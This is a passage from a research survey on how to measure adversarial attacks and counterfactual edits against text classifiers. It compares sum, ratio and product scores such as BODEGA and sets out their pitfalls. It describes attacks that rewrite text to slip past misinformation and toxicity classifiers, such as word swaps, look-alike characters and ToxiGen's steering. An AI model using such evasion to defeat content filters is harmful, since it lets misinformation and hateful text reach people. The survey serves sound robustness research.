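They recommend reporting both parts, and suggest *S* only for cases where a single number is needed. To adapt *S* to classifiers, they suggest setting the target loss to 1 if the classifier errs and 0 if it doesn't, and changing the success threshold. With a threshold of 1, any rewrite that fools the classifier would pass if it had even slight similarity to the original. If a researcher raises the threshold to 1 + τ, a rewrite passes only if the prediction is wrong and the similarity exceeds τ, which is the same test as in the strict view. For classifiers, then, the sum differs from a constraint only if researchers drop the cut-off and average *S* as a graded score.

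### Dividing the change in output by the change in input

Henderson, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Gain*, took a ratio from control theory, where engineers call a system stable if a small disturbance has only a proportionally small effect. For a model *f*, an original *x* and a rewrite *x*<sub>adv</sub>, the gain is

β = *D*<sub>out</sub>(*f*(*x*), *f*(*x*<sub>adv</sub>)) / *D*<sub>in</sub>(*x*, *x*<sub>adv</sub>)

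where *D*<sub>out</sub> and *D*<sub>in</sub> are distances between the two outputs and the two inputs. The researcher chooses both. For a classifier, *D*<sub>out</sub> can be 1 if the label changes and 0 otherwise, or it can measure how far the predicted probabilities moved. *D*<sub>in</sub> can be a cosine distance between sentence embeddings or a count of changed words.

A high gain means that a small change to the input caused a large change in the output. The attacker may rewrite as much as they like, but a larger rewrite must change the output more to reach the same gain. This suits tasks such as summarisation, where nobody knows exactly how the correct output should change. It also allows for the possibility that the model was right to change its output.

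A high gain is therefore not proof of an error, so Henderson and colleagues compare it with a baseline, the same ratio computed for random pairs of ordinary texts from the dataset. If an attack produces much more gain than ordinary pairs do, the model has probably made a mistake. For short film reviews, with input distances from the sentence encoder InferSent and output distances from the predicted probabilities, the average gain was 0.85 for ordinary pairs and 13.75 for attacked reviews. However, the confidence bounds for the second figure ran from −1.93 to 25.32, a range that includes the baseline and negative values, which a ratio of two distances should never take. A few very large ratios probably dominate the average. When the input distance was the number of changed words, the averages were 0.008 and 0.121 with narrow bounds, but that distance is the same whether a word is replaced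 by a synonym or an antonym.

The enormous ratios come from input distances near zero. In one example, the attack added "fiorentino brio" to "a benign but forgettable sci fi diversion". The classifier moved from 98% negative to 98% positive, the encoder measured a distance of 0.0 between the two texts, and the gain was infinite. In a news story, the attack changed a "hamas-led" government to a "gaza-israel" one. The encoder again measured a distance of 0.00, and the gain was 4,693.82, finite only because Henderson and colleagues had added a tiny constant to the denominator. This rewrite got a huge score because the encoder did not detect that the two descriptions differ in meaning, and a ratio magnifies that kind of error more than a sum or product would.

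The ratio worked better on the phrase "ranks among willams' best screen work", to which the attack added "cram cheesy". The encoder measured a larger change, and the gain of 1.34 was close to the baseline. Henderson and colleagues reasonably conclude that the model may have responded to a real change in sentiment.

Averaging the ratio over many texts can still reverse a sensible ranking. For example, an attack that changes the label of only one text in 100, at a distance of 0.001, would have an average gain of 10. An attack that changes all 100 labels, each at a distance of 0.15, would average only 6.7.

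### Multiplying evasion and similarity

The best-known joint score for text classifiers is a product. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2023), in *Verifying the Robustness of Automatic Credibility Assessment*, introduced it with BODEGA, a benchmark for attacks on classifiers that detect misinformation. They reject a fixed similarity threshold because there is no easy way to find one that guarantees the true label. How many words can an attacker swap in a news article before it stops being credible? Their score for each text is

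BODEGA score = confusion × semantic similarity × character similarity

Confusion is 1 if the prediction changes and 0 if it doesn't. Semantic similarity is BLEURT, limited to values from 0 to 1. For longer texts, the program matches up the sentences of the two versions and averages BLEURT over the pairs. Character similarity is

1 − (Levenshtein distance / length of the longer text)

with both counted in characters. This part gives credit for visual tricks such as writing "call" as "ca||", which a reader may not notice. The benchmark then averages the product over all the texts, and every failed attack contributes a zero.

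Przybyła and colleagues ran eight attacks on four tasks, with about 400 texts in each task. The classifiers had to recognise articles from hyperpartisan news sites, sentences that use propaganda techniques, false claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and Twitter threads that spread rumours. The four classifiers ranged from a small recurrent network to Gemma 7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. The table shows five of the attacks on the propaganda task, averaged over the classifiers. The two similarity columns cover only rewrites that changed the prediction.

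| Attack | Evasion rate | Semantic similarity | Character similarity | BODEGA score | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.49 | 887 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.46 | 76 |
| TextFooler | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.41 | 62 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.26 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 27 |
| SCPN | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 12 |

BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words with suggestions from BERT, had the best score on the other three tasks: 0.56 on hyperpartisan news, 0.57 on fact checking and 0.25 on rumours. DeepWordBug edits individual characters, so its output stays close to the original but often fails to change the prediction. SCPN, which paraphrases whole sentences, is an example of why evasion alone is a poor measure of an attack's quality. On hyperpartisan news it changed 82% of the predictions, more than any attack except BERT-ATTACK. But its output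 had a semantic similarity of 0.09 and a character similarity of 0.02 to the original, and its joint score was 0.00.

Larger classifiers were not consistently safer. When the attacker tried to get false claims past the fact checker, the best attack scored 0.41 against BERT and 0.52 against Gemma 7B. On hyperpartisan news, the best attack scored higher against BERT (0.57) than against Gemma 7B (0.31). We can't tell from the joint score alone whether a higher score means the classifier was easier to fool or the attack needed smaller edits.

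Przybyła and colleagues also read the 20 highest-scoring rewrites in each task, all from BERT-ATTACK against the recurrent network, and found that 66 of the 80 (82.5%) kept the original meaning. The count was 20 for propaganda, 19 for news, 15 for fact checking and 12 for rumours. One of the failed rewrites made a true claim about the film *Hannah and Her Sisters* false by changing a single character, from "1986" to "1987".

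These were the highest-scoring rewrites, so the rest are probably worse. The standard was also fairly generous. Fifteen rewrites counted as successes because their changes, however large, affected only a few less important sentences. In one of these, a news story about the recapture of east Aleppo, a sentence now says that the army had retaken "south Aleppo". That sentence is wrong, although the article's hyperpartisan label may well still be correct.

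Other researchers have adopted the score. Przybyła, Wu and colleagues (2024) used it to rank the teams in a competition in *Overview of the CLEF-2024 CheckThat! Lab Task 6*, and Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2024) applied it to rewrites by language models in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*. The joint score can rank attacks differently from evasion rate alone. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), the new attack usually had the highest evasion rate, but another attack, OpenFact, had better joint scores against BERT and its successor RoBERTa because its rewrites had higher semantic similarity.

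### Why the order of averaging matters

Researchers in text style transfer had already run into a problem with joint scores. A style transfer program rewrites a sentence in another style, such as formal or Shakespearean English, and tries to keep the meaning. A classifier then checks the new style. The program isn't trying to fool this classifier, as an adversarial attack would, but the joint score works the same way because a good rewrite has to change one label and preserve everything else.

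Krishna, Wieting and Iyyer (2020), in *Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation*, surveyed 23 papers and found that only five combined their measures into one number. Some of those five averaged each measure over the whole test set before combining them. To show how this can mislead, Krishna and colleagues built a system that does no style transfer. It either copies its input or returns a random sentence already in the target style. The copies score well on similarity, and the random sentences score well on style. On a dataset of formal and informal sentences, the geometric mean of the system's average style accuracy, similarity and fluency was 58.9, higher than the 58.7 and 58.5 of two real style transfer systems.

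Their solution is to multiply the three measures for each sentence *x* in the test set **X** before averaging:

*J* = (1/|**X**|) Σ ACC(*x*) · SIM(*x*) · FL(*x*)

ACC is 1 if the classifier finds the target style and 0 otherwise. FL is 1 if the text is fluent and 0 otherwise, and SIM is a graded similarity score. The table shows *J* next to the product of the three averages. All the figures are percentages.

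| System | Style accuracy | Similarity | Fluency | Product of averages | Average of products (*J*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy or random sentence | 58.9 | 38.9 | 89.1 | 20.4 | 7.3 |
| UNMT, a real system | 78.5 | 49.1 | 52.5 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| DLSM, a real system | 78.0 | 47.7 | 53.7 | 20.0 | 18.6 |

The two scores need to be multiplied for each sentence before averaging, because the product of the averages still puts the fake system first. For two quantities *A* and *B*, the average of *AB* equals the average of *A* times the average of *B*, plus their covariance. The product of the averages omits the covariance, which is strongly negative for the fake system because it gets the style right on the sentences where it gets the meaning wrong.

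An attack on a classifier could exploit the same gap. Suppose it leaves half the texts unchanged and replaces the other half with unrelated text that changes the prediction. Its evasion rate is 50% and its average similarity is 0.5, so the product of the averages is 0.25, even though no rewrite both changes the prediction and preserves the meaning. The BODEGA score would be about zero, because it multiplies the scores for each text before averaging.

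In *Evaluating adversarial attacks against multiple fact verification systems* (2019), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues define an attack's potency as the product of two averages, the share of its claims that are correct (grammatical and properly labelled) and the average error rate of the systems under attack. People judged correctness on a sample of about 100 claims per attack. An attack that combined WordNet synonyms with automatic paraphrasing caused the most errors, 65.6%, but only 34% of its claims were correct. Its potency was 22.3%, about half the 43.5% for unmodified test claims. Hand-written rules caused 63.2% errors with 89.5% correct claims, for a potency of 56.5%.

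Potency doesn't show whether the correct claims were the ones that caused the errors. A claim with the wrong label can easily count as an "error" when the system is right, so the correct claims and the misclassified claims may well be different ones. The averages show only that between 0% and 34% of the synonym attack's claims were both correct and misclassified, compared with between 52.7% and 63.2% for the hand-written rules. Ignoring sampling error, the rules therefore have the higher share whatever the overlap, but if the averages were closer, potency could rank the attacks in the wrong order.

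Both practices continue in style transfer. PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), a competition to make toxic messages polite, computes a product for each message and averages the results, though its organisers prefer human judgement for the final decision. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) uses the geometric mean of accuracy, content preservation and fluency as an overall score. *Style Transfer with Multi-iteration Preference Optimization* (2024) multiplies style, meaning and fluency.

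### Trading evasion against meaning

Even with the right order of averaging, very different attacks can tie. Suppose attack A changes the prediction on half the texts with perfect fidelity and leaves the other half unchanged, while attack B changes the prediction on every text with a fidelity of 0.5. Under a product, both average 0.5. Under the sum *S*, adapted to classifiers, A scores 2 on half the texts and 1 on the rest, and B scores 1.5 on all of them, so both average 1.5. A strict threshold at 0.8 gives A a success rate of 50% and B a rate of zero. This difference matters for repairing the classifier, because A has found real errors on half the texts and B may not have found any.

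The BODEGA results for hyperpartisan news show something close to this. The genetic attack changed 81% of predictions with a semantic similarity of 0.48, and BAE changed 60% with a similarity of 0.61. Their joint scores were 0.38 and 0.36.

The tie between attacks A and B would be correct if the similarity score were the probability that a rewrite keeps its meaning. Half of the rewrites with a fidelity of 0.5 would then keep their meaning, the two attacks would have the same number of joint successes on average, and the average product would be the expected rate of joint success. But BLEURT estimates a quality rating, and the Levenshtein part measures how much of the spelling survives. The BODEGA paper doesn't show that their product behaves like a probability, and its manual check covers only the top of the range. A score of 0.49 can therefore be used to rank an attack, but it doesn't mean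 that 49% of the texts exposed an error.

Another weakness of sums is that gains in evasion offset losses in meaning at a fixed rate, even when no meaning is left. A rewrite that fools the classifier but has nothing in common with the original scores 1, the same as an untouched text. A product gives both of them 0, because a single text must change the prediction and keep some similarity to score above zero. With a product, evasion and similarity can offset each other in this way only when researchers average over many texts.

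BODEGA's character score also penalises good paraphrases. Thorne and colleagues give two rewrites of the claim "Bullitt is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni". One, "There is a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni called Bullitt", keeps the meaning. The other, "Bullitt is not a movie directed by Phillip D'Antoni", reverses it. The paraphrase takes 22 character edits and is 60 characters long, so its character similarity is 1 − 22/60 = 0.63. The negation takes four edits and is 51 characters long, so it gets 1 − 4/51 = 0.92. If both changed the prediction, the negation would have the higher joint score unless its BLEURT score were less than about 69% of the paraphrase's. BLEURT's training included contradictions, so it may score the negation that low. In BODEGA's fact-checking task, the gap in character similarity would be smaller because each text also contains the evidence.

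The character part of the score hardly matters for attacks that change a few words in a long article, since it is nearly always above 0.9. It matters most for SCPN. On the propaganda task, multiplying only evasion and semantic similarity gives SCPN about 0.21, the same as DeepWordBug. Including the character part lowers SCPN to 0.11 but leaves DeepWordBug at 0.20. SCPN's low score is fair because its paraphrases were poor, but a better paraphraser would face the same penalty.

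Przybyła and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They write that an ideal measure would account for the type of text, and they suggest weighting the component scores differently for each genre. Finding those weights would require a study with human annotators, which they leave to future work. They also report the component scores alongside the product, which is a fair answer to the charge of hiding information, though it means that readers need more than the single number.

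The strongest practical argument for a joint score is that many systems are adjustable, and someone has to choose the setting. *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019) found that all the models it compared preserved less content as they changed the style more strongly. Krishna and colleagues' program has a setting for how freely it chooses words. Between the lowest and highest settings they tried, style accuracy on the formality data rose from 67.7% to 76.8%, similarity fell from 72.5 to 62.9, and *J* fell from 45.5 to 38.3, so the lowest setting was better by *J*. For rewriting between Shakespeare and tweets, the same change raised *J* from 8.7 to 13.9. With only the separate measures, a developer would have to decide in each case how much similarity to give up for a point of accuracy.

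A joint score can also include a minimum for each part. *Unsupervised Evaluation Metrics and Learning Criteria for Non-Parallel Textual Transfer* gives a sentence credit only for accuracy above 63 and similarity above 71, both out of 100, and then takes the geometric mean of these two margins and a third for fluency. If accuracy or similarity is below its minimum, the score is zero. The minimums came from annotators' choices of the better sentence in each of 300 pairs. A similar minimum for similarity would break the tie between attacks A and B, because B's rewrites would score zero. It would also bring back a cut-off, which someone would have to set from human judgements, much as Morris and colleagues did for their constraints.

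## Reporting evasion and similarity separately

Products, sums and minimums all require someone to decide in advance how much lost meaning a changed prediction is worth. The third view is that researchers should report evasion and similarity as separate numbers and leave that decision to the people who use the results.

No single weighting of evasion and similarity suits both a security tester and a doctor. Singh and colleagues recommend GAversary for uses where fidelity matters less, such as offline security tests in finance and medicine. Fidelity matters more to a doctor who asks a model to explain its prediction. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as being at high risk of heart disease. Asked what would have to be different, the model answers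 that it would have predicted low risk at 110. If 130 would have been enough, that answer would mislead the patient.

Separate numbers also show which goal a method missed. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) compares its program, iFlip, with three other generators of counterfactual text. Two of the three, FIZLE and Causal What-Ifs, both score about 0.3 on news stories if we multiply the label flip rate by the average similarity. But FIZLE changed only 42% of the predictions, with a similarity of 0.71, while Causal What-Ifs changed 64%, with a similarity of 0.46. A developer couldn't tell from the product that FIZLE needs bolder edits and Causal What-Ifs needs smaller ones.

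### The usual measures for counterfactual text

*A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation*, which covers 66 studies, lists measures that researchers commonly report side by side. They include the share of rewrites that reach the desired label, closeness to the original, fluency, and diversity (the average distance between counterfactuals for the same text).

The survey defines the task itself as a search for the nearest text *c* that the classifier *f* assigns to the desired label *y*′:

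minimise dist(*x*, *c*) subject to *f*(*c*) = *y*′

As in LBA, the goal is to improve closeness on the condition that the prediction changes. Some generators instead minimize a weighted sum, dist(*x*, *c*) + λ·ℓ(*f*(*c*), *y*′), where ℓ measures how far the classifier's output is from the desired label. A larger λ gives more weight to reaching that label and less to closeness. By choosing λ, the designer has already traded one goal against the other, even if the evaluation reports them separately.

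Wang and colleagues report the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the original and the counterfactual, perplexity under GPT-2, and the label flip rate. Let *M* be the classifier, *x*<sub>i</sub> one of *N* originals, and *x̃*<sub>i</sub> its counterfactual.

Label flip rate = (1/*N*) Σ 1{*M*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) ≠ *M*(*x̃*<sub>i</sub>)}

iFlip asks a language model for a counterfactual and runs the classifier on it. If the prediction isn't the target label, the language model gets feedback and tries again, up to five times. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of influential words, a written critique or a combination of these. Of the rivals, CGG tells the language model which words matter most, FIZLE simply asks for a minimal edit, and Causal What-Ifs has the model revise its own work without outside feedback. The table shows the results against BERT when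 Llama 3.3 70B wrote the counterfactuals.

| | Film reviews: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity | News: flip rate | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 0.887 | 0.869 | 52.8 | 0.526 | 0.694 | 122.4 |
| FIZLE | 0.924 | 0.868 | 34.9 | 0.416 | 0.707 | 56.6 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 0.922 | 0.788 | 31.9 | 0.636 | 0.461 | 43.6 |
| iFlip, written critique | 0.996 | 0.895 | 36.9 | 0.900 | 0.527 | 63.9 |
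| iFlip, combined feedback | 1.000 | 0.896 | 34.5 | 0.975 | 0.460 | 66.3 |

On film reviews, iFlip with combined feedback changed every prediction and also stayed closest to the originals. On news, the same version had the highest flip rate but the lowest similarity. CGG's news stories had much higher perplexity than the others, so they may read badly.

Wang and colleagues summarise their results as a 78.8% gain in flip rate and a 4.95% loss of similarity. These are relative changes on two different scales, so the loss is not necessarily small compared with the gain. Results also differ widely between settings, which the averages do not show. With Qwen3-32B writing the news stories, FIZLE had a flip rate of 0.164 and a similarity of 0.864. iFlip with a written critique raised the flip rate to 0.732, but similarity fell to 0.536.

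Separate scores let users choose their own point on such a trade-off. Wang and colleagues found that similarity fell faster after the fourth round of revision, and they suggest stopping after three or four rounds when fidelity matters. Three participants also rated counterfactuals for ten news stories on a six-point scale. Their overall satisfaction averaged 5.13 for iFlip with a written critique, 2.93 for FIZLE and 2.67 for CGG. The study was very small, and participants judged how well each text showed how to reach a different outcome, which favours texts that change the prediction. None of the three questions concerned closeness to the original.

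A full set of scores can still mislead if some methods discard their worst output before scoring. According to the survey, generators that use GPT-2 to filter out nonsensical sentences often score better on fluency than those that don't.

### What similarity means when a label should change

The ideal similarity for an adversarial text is 1, if the score measures the meaning that must be preserved. A counterfactual text should change one attribute and keep everything else. Changing "It is a fantastic moment" to "It is a terrible moment" is an excellent edit if the target is sentiment, but a failed paraphrase. Sentence-embedding cosine gives one number for the whole change, so it can't separate what the new label required from what was unnecessary.

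Changing a text's label can require changing much of its content. One news story in the iFlip data reports that British athletics has appointed a psychologist for the 2008 Olympics. To make it a business story, a writer would have to remove the athletics and the Olympics, which are most of the content. This may partly explain why every method in the table scores much lower on news than on film reviews. A similarity of 0.5 could come from careless rewriting or from an efficient edit to a story that needed many changes.

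To tell the two apart, a researcher would need to know the distance to the nearest text with the other label. Nobody can search every English sentence to find that text. Mayne and colleagues avoided the problem by using inputs so simple that they could check every possible one.

### Flipping a prediction with the smallest edit

Mayne and colleagues studied self-generated counterfactuals, in which a language model explains its own prediction by changing the input so that its prediction would change. They built three datasets containing every combination of a few features. One describes people by age and education, and the model predicts whether they earn more than $50,000. Another describes houses by floor area, bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, and the model predicts whether the price exceeds $1.5 million. The third describes patients by age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, and the model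 predicts heart disease. Each dataset has between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, which a template turns into ordinary English.

The researchers first had a model classify every case, so they knew exactly where its predictions changed. For each case, they then asked the model to revise the data so that it would have given the other answer. In one prompt, they asked only for such a revision. In a separate prompt, they asked for the smallest one and explained how they would measure size. They then looked up the model's earlier prediction for the revised case, which it had made without seeing the original.

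They measured size with Gower's distance, which divides the change in each feature by that feature's range and averages the results. For a case *z*, its revision *z*′ and the nearest case *z*<sub>M</sub> with the other prediction,

excess distance = *d*(*z*, *z*′) − *d*(*z*, *z*<sub>M</sub>)

This is 0 for a perfectly minimal revision. The reported average includes only revisions that changed the prediction. The researchers also measured the exact-match rate, the share of all cases in which the model found a nearest possible counterfactual. The table gives the results for o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025.

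| | Any revision: flip rate | Excess distance | Exact match | Smallest revision: flip rate | Excess distance | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 4.3% | 49.6% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 0.0% | 40.3% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 0.0% | 31.8% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

With the first prompt, o3 always changed its prediction, but its edits were much larger than necessary. When it had to make a house worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset 46% of the time. With the second prompt, its edits were usually too small to change the prediction. The six other models showed the same pattern. The average flip rate of all seven models on the income data fell from 97% to 36%, and no model had more than 32% exact matches on any dataset.

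o3's self-explanations had a perfect flip rate with the first prompt and a very good excess distance with the second, so neither number alone would have revealed the problem.

The data did not make this trade-off necessary, because every case has a nearest counterfactual whenever a model predicts both labels somewhere in a dataset. Mayne and colleagues also tested whether the models could use the distance measure, and o3 picked the nearest of four houses in all 1,000 trials. Unstable predictions were not the main cause either. For Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the revisions that had failed on the income data still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question.

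The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own behaviour well. In 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces, a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 never explicitly tried to predict its own behaviour. Telling it to do so raised its flip rate on house prices only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and also raised its excess distance. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current models.

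### Pareto fronts

Readers can sometimes compare attacks using separate evasion and similarity scores without choosing weights for them. One attack *dominates* another if it is better on one score and no worse on the other. Anyone who wants more of both can discard a dominated attack, whatever weights they would give the two. The attacks that no other attack dominates form the *Pareto front*.

Singh and colleagues report enough numbers to try this on GAversary and its two rivals. The table shows the results of the three attacks on BERT, whose accuracy was 84.2% on the original film reviews and 95.1% on the original news stories. Lower accuracy after the attack means more evasion.

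| | Reviews: accuracy | Similarity | Words changed | Queries | News: accuracy | Similarity | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 36.5% | 0.85 | 13.7% | 63 | 81.6% | 0.93 | 7.3% | 123 |
| A2T | 59.8% | 0.87 | 12.0% | 18 | 82.9% | 0.91 | 7.7% | 27 |
| GAversary | 19.5% | 0.84 | 20.7% | 133 | 73.2% | 0.88 | 12.3% | 218 |

On film reviews, all three attacks are on the front for accuracy and similarity. GAversary fools BERT most often, A2T stays closest to the originals, and BAE is between them on both. On news, BAE dominates A2T because it lowers accuracy further and has a higher similarity. The margins are small, however, and A2T returns to the front if the number of queries counts as a third goal, since it needs fewer than a quarter as many as BAE. Adding goals tends to leave more attacks on the front because each one gives an attack another chance to avoid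 being dominated. Counterfactual generators have a similar problem, according to the survey. Improving one measure can worsen another, so few methods lead on every measure and it is hard to say which is best.

A poor attack can also be on the Pareto front. An attack that leaves every text unchanged has a similarity of 1 and no evasion, so only an attack that changes some predictions while keeping a similarity of 1 could dominate it. An attack that replaces every text with an unrelated one from another class can be hard to dominate too, because it may have nearly perfect evasion despite having almost no similarity.

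Some attacks use several goals during the search itself. HydraText, from Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Effective and Imperceptible Adversarial Textual Attack via Multi-objectivization*, treats a rewrite as a set *S* of substitutions, with at most one for each word, and looks for

max (*f*<sub>1</sub>(*S*), *f*<sub>2</sub>(*S*), *f*<sub>3</sub>(*S*))

where *f*<sub>1</sub> measures how well the rewrite fools the classifier, *f*<sub>2</sub> is minus the number of words replaced, and *f*<sub>3</sub> is similarity to the original. The motivation came from running an ordinary greedy attack, which pursues only the first goal, on four film reviews. As the attack came closer to fooling BERT, the number of replaced words rose quickly and similarity fell. An earlier multi-objective attack produced a set of undominated rewrites and then needed weights to choose one. HydraText's search returns a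 single successful rewrite without that step.

In HydraText's search, each point on the front is one rewrite, and all three scores describe that rewrite. When a researcher plots whole attacks instead, each point combines an attack's evasion rate with its average similarity, so the texts that evaded the classifier may not be the ones that stayed close to the original.

### What two averages leave open

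Suppose that a share *p* of the rewrites evade the classifier and a share *q* keep their meaning. The share that do both, *J*, can't be larger than either, so it is at most min(*p*, *q*). The share that do at least one is *p* + *q* − *J*, which can't exceed 1, so *J* is at least *p* + *q* − 1. It also can't be negative. Together,

max(0, *p* + *q* − 1) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*p*, *q*)

The two shares alone can't narrow this range any further.

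For example, suppose three attacks on 100 texts each have *p* = *q* = 0.5. The first finds good paraphrases that fool the classifier for 50 texts and ruins the other 50 without changing their predictions, so its joint success rate is 50%. The second is the earlier attack that leaves half the texts unchanged and replaces the rest with unrelated text, so its joint success rate is zero. In the third, evasion and meaning preservation are independent, and the joint success rate is 25%. Reporting evasion and meaning preservation separately would give 50% and 50% for all three.

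The width of the range is the smallest of *p*, *q*, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*. The range is widest when both shares are one half, and its width is zero when either is 0 or 1. iFlip with combined feedback changed every prediction on film reviews, so its separate scores determine joint success exactly. If *p* and *q* are both 0.9, joint success must be between 80% and 90%, which may be precise enough. But many attacks and generators have middling scores on at least one goal.

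The same reasoning applies to an average similarity score *m*, as long as each score lies between 0 and 1. If failed rewrites count as zero, the average similarity over all texts is between max(0, *p* + *m* − 1) and min(*p*, *m*). FIZLE's news stories from Qwen3-32B had a flip rate of 0.164 and an average similarity of 0.864, the highest of any method with that generator. If that average covers all the rewrites, the average for those that changed the prediction could be anywhere from 0.17 to 1, so the high score may come almost entirely from edits too small to change the prediction.

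iFlip with combined feedback had a flip rate of 0.975 and a similarity of 0.465 in the same setting, so the similarity of its successful rewrites must lie between 0.45 and 0.48. With failures counted as zero, it has at least 0.44, while FIZLE has at most 0.164. The bounds are enough to put iFlip ahead on that joint measure. They are not enough to show which program makes the closer edit when it does change a prediction.

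### Measuring preservation among the successes

The remedy is to measure meaning preservation only among the texts that evade the classifier. If *r* is the share of those texts that keep their meaning, then *r* = *J*/*p*, and so

*J* = *p* × *r*

This is exact, whether or not evasion and meaning are related. For the three example attacks, *p* is always 0.5, but *r* is 1 for the first, 0 for the second and 0.5 for the third. A researcher can still report two numbers, and readers can multiply them to get the joint success rate. The estimate of about 66% for LBA used this method.

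Reporting the flip rate and the average similarity of the flipped texts also works for graded scores, including BODEGA's, because the product of the two equals the average similarity over all texts with failures counted as zero. If fluency matters as well, the third number should be the share of fluent texts among those that both evade and keep their meaning. An average over all texts wouldn't show whether those particular texts are fluent.

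Mayne and colleagues' results for the prompt that asked for the smallest revision illustrate the calculation. A revision counts as an exact match only if it changes the prediction and is as small as possible, so dividing the exact-match rate by the flip rate gives the share of successful revisions that were minimal.

| | Flip rate (*p*) | Minimal among flips (*r*) | Minimal and flipped (*p* × *r*) |
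|---|---|---|---|
| Income: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 67.1% | 31% | 20.7% |
| Income: Gemma 2 27B | 50.0% | 63% | 31.5% |
| House prices: o3 | 40.3% | 59% | 23.9% |
| House prices: DeepSeek-R1 32B | 12.8% | 91% | 11.6% |

Claude Sonnet 3.7 changed more predictions than Gemma 2, but Gemma 2 found more counterfactuals that were both successful and minimal. On house prices, DeepSeek-R1 had a much higher share of minimal revisions among its successes than o3, but o3 found twice as many minimal revisions overall. A researcher who reported only *r* would overrate a method that rarely succeeds but makes minimal revisions when it does.

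The conditional figure can also cover different texts for each method. According to Mayne and colleagues, the cautious edits that changed a prediction were for cases that started close to the point where the model changes its answer. The fall in o3's excess distance on house prices, from 0.42 to 0.01, therefore reflects both smaller edits and easier cases. A fairer comparison of edit size would use only the cases that succeeded under both prompts. Mayne and colleagues accept that their average leaves out the failures, and hope for measures that include both successes and failures.

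Measuring *r* saves work, because readers have to judge only the rewrites that changed the prediction. But an attack that rarely succeeds may leave few rewrites to judge. With 100 texts and a flip rate of 16%, *r* is estimated from only 16 rewrites, and if half of those keep their meaning, the standard error is about 12 percentage points. Comparing *r* between a weak attack and a strong one requires starting with more texts for the weak one.

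## Which meaning has to be kept

*r* depends on what counts as keeping the meaning. A rewrite might have to keep everything the original says, only its true label, or its effect on the intended reader. The same small edit can meet one standard and fail another.

| Edit | Full content | True label | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Why" becomes "wherefore" (task: Modern or Early Modern English) | Kept | Changed | Mostly kept, though the word sounds old |
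| Another composer replaces Philip Glass in "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd" (task: sentiment) | Changed | Kept | Still puts people off the film, but sends them to the wrong CD |
| Look-alike characters replace some letters in an advertisement (task: spam) | Kept | Kept | Lost if the odd spelling makes readers suspicious |

Keeping the full content is a strict standard because any changed detail breaks it, yet "wherefore" shows that it doesn't guarantee the true label.

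An attack must at least preserve the text's true label for a researcher to say that the classifier made an error. This requirement is too weak on its own, because an attacker could always succeed by replacing a negative review with any other negative review that the classifier already gets wrong. A researcher who cares about the label also has to limit how much the text may change, or name a purpose that it must still serve.

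### What the attacker needs from the reader

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that researchers should base that purpose on the goals of real attackers. Morris and colleagues built their four kinds of constraint on this work.

Most of the cases that Gilmer and colleagues describe involve images or video, but they also apply to text. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match must keep it watchable, but the viewers are on the attacker's side and don't mind obvious cropping. Someone who posts compromising pictures of a particular person needs that person to stay recognisable, and the viewer is a neutral third party. A spammer can write anything that delivers the advertisement, so there may be no original text to measure similarity against.

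Gilmer and colleagues also looked for real cases in which an attacker needs a change that nobody could detect by comparing the two versions, but found no compelling example. An attack may last longer if people notice it less, but it can work without this advantage.

Readers of an attacked text rarely have the original beside them. Morris and colleagues' raters saw both texts with the differences highlighted, so their scores measure how much content was kept more than how the text affects an ordinary reader. Whether a text looks suspicious also depends on where it appears. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence could pass unnoticed in a kindergartner's homework but stand out in an academic paper.

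### Harm as the property to keep

Text rewritten to get past a filter for harmful content only has to stay harmful. The attacker can change names, details and wording. In two studies from 2022, people judged whether text that had passed a classifier was in fact harmful.

*ToxiGen* (Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues, 2022) used the language model GPT-3 to write statements about 13 minority groups, giving it toxic or harmless examples to imitate. In an adversarial version, a toxicity classifier called HateBERT helped choose each word, steering text that began from toxic examples towards wording that HateBERT rated as harmless. A harmless rating could mean either that the text had fooled the classifier or that it had become harmless, so three crowd workers with experience of labelling toxic language rated how harmful each statement was from 1 to 5. An average above 3 counted as toxic.

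The researchers ran both versions on the same 62 toxic prompts. The workers judged 67.7% of the ordinary statements toxic, but only 40.3% of the steered ones. Steering had often removed the toxicity instead of hiding it. A larger sample of 8,960 statements showed the opposite. Among those from toxic prompts, 66.9% of the steered statements were judged toxic, compared with 57.9% of the ordinary ones. The prompts in that sample were not matched, so the smaller test is better evidence of how steering affects the output for a given prompt.

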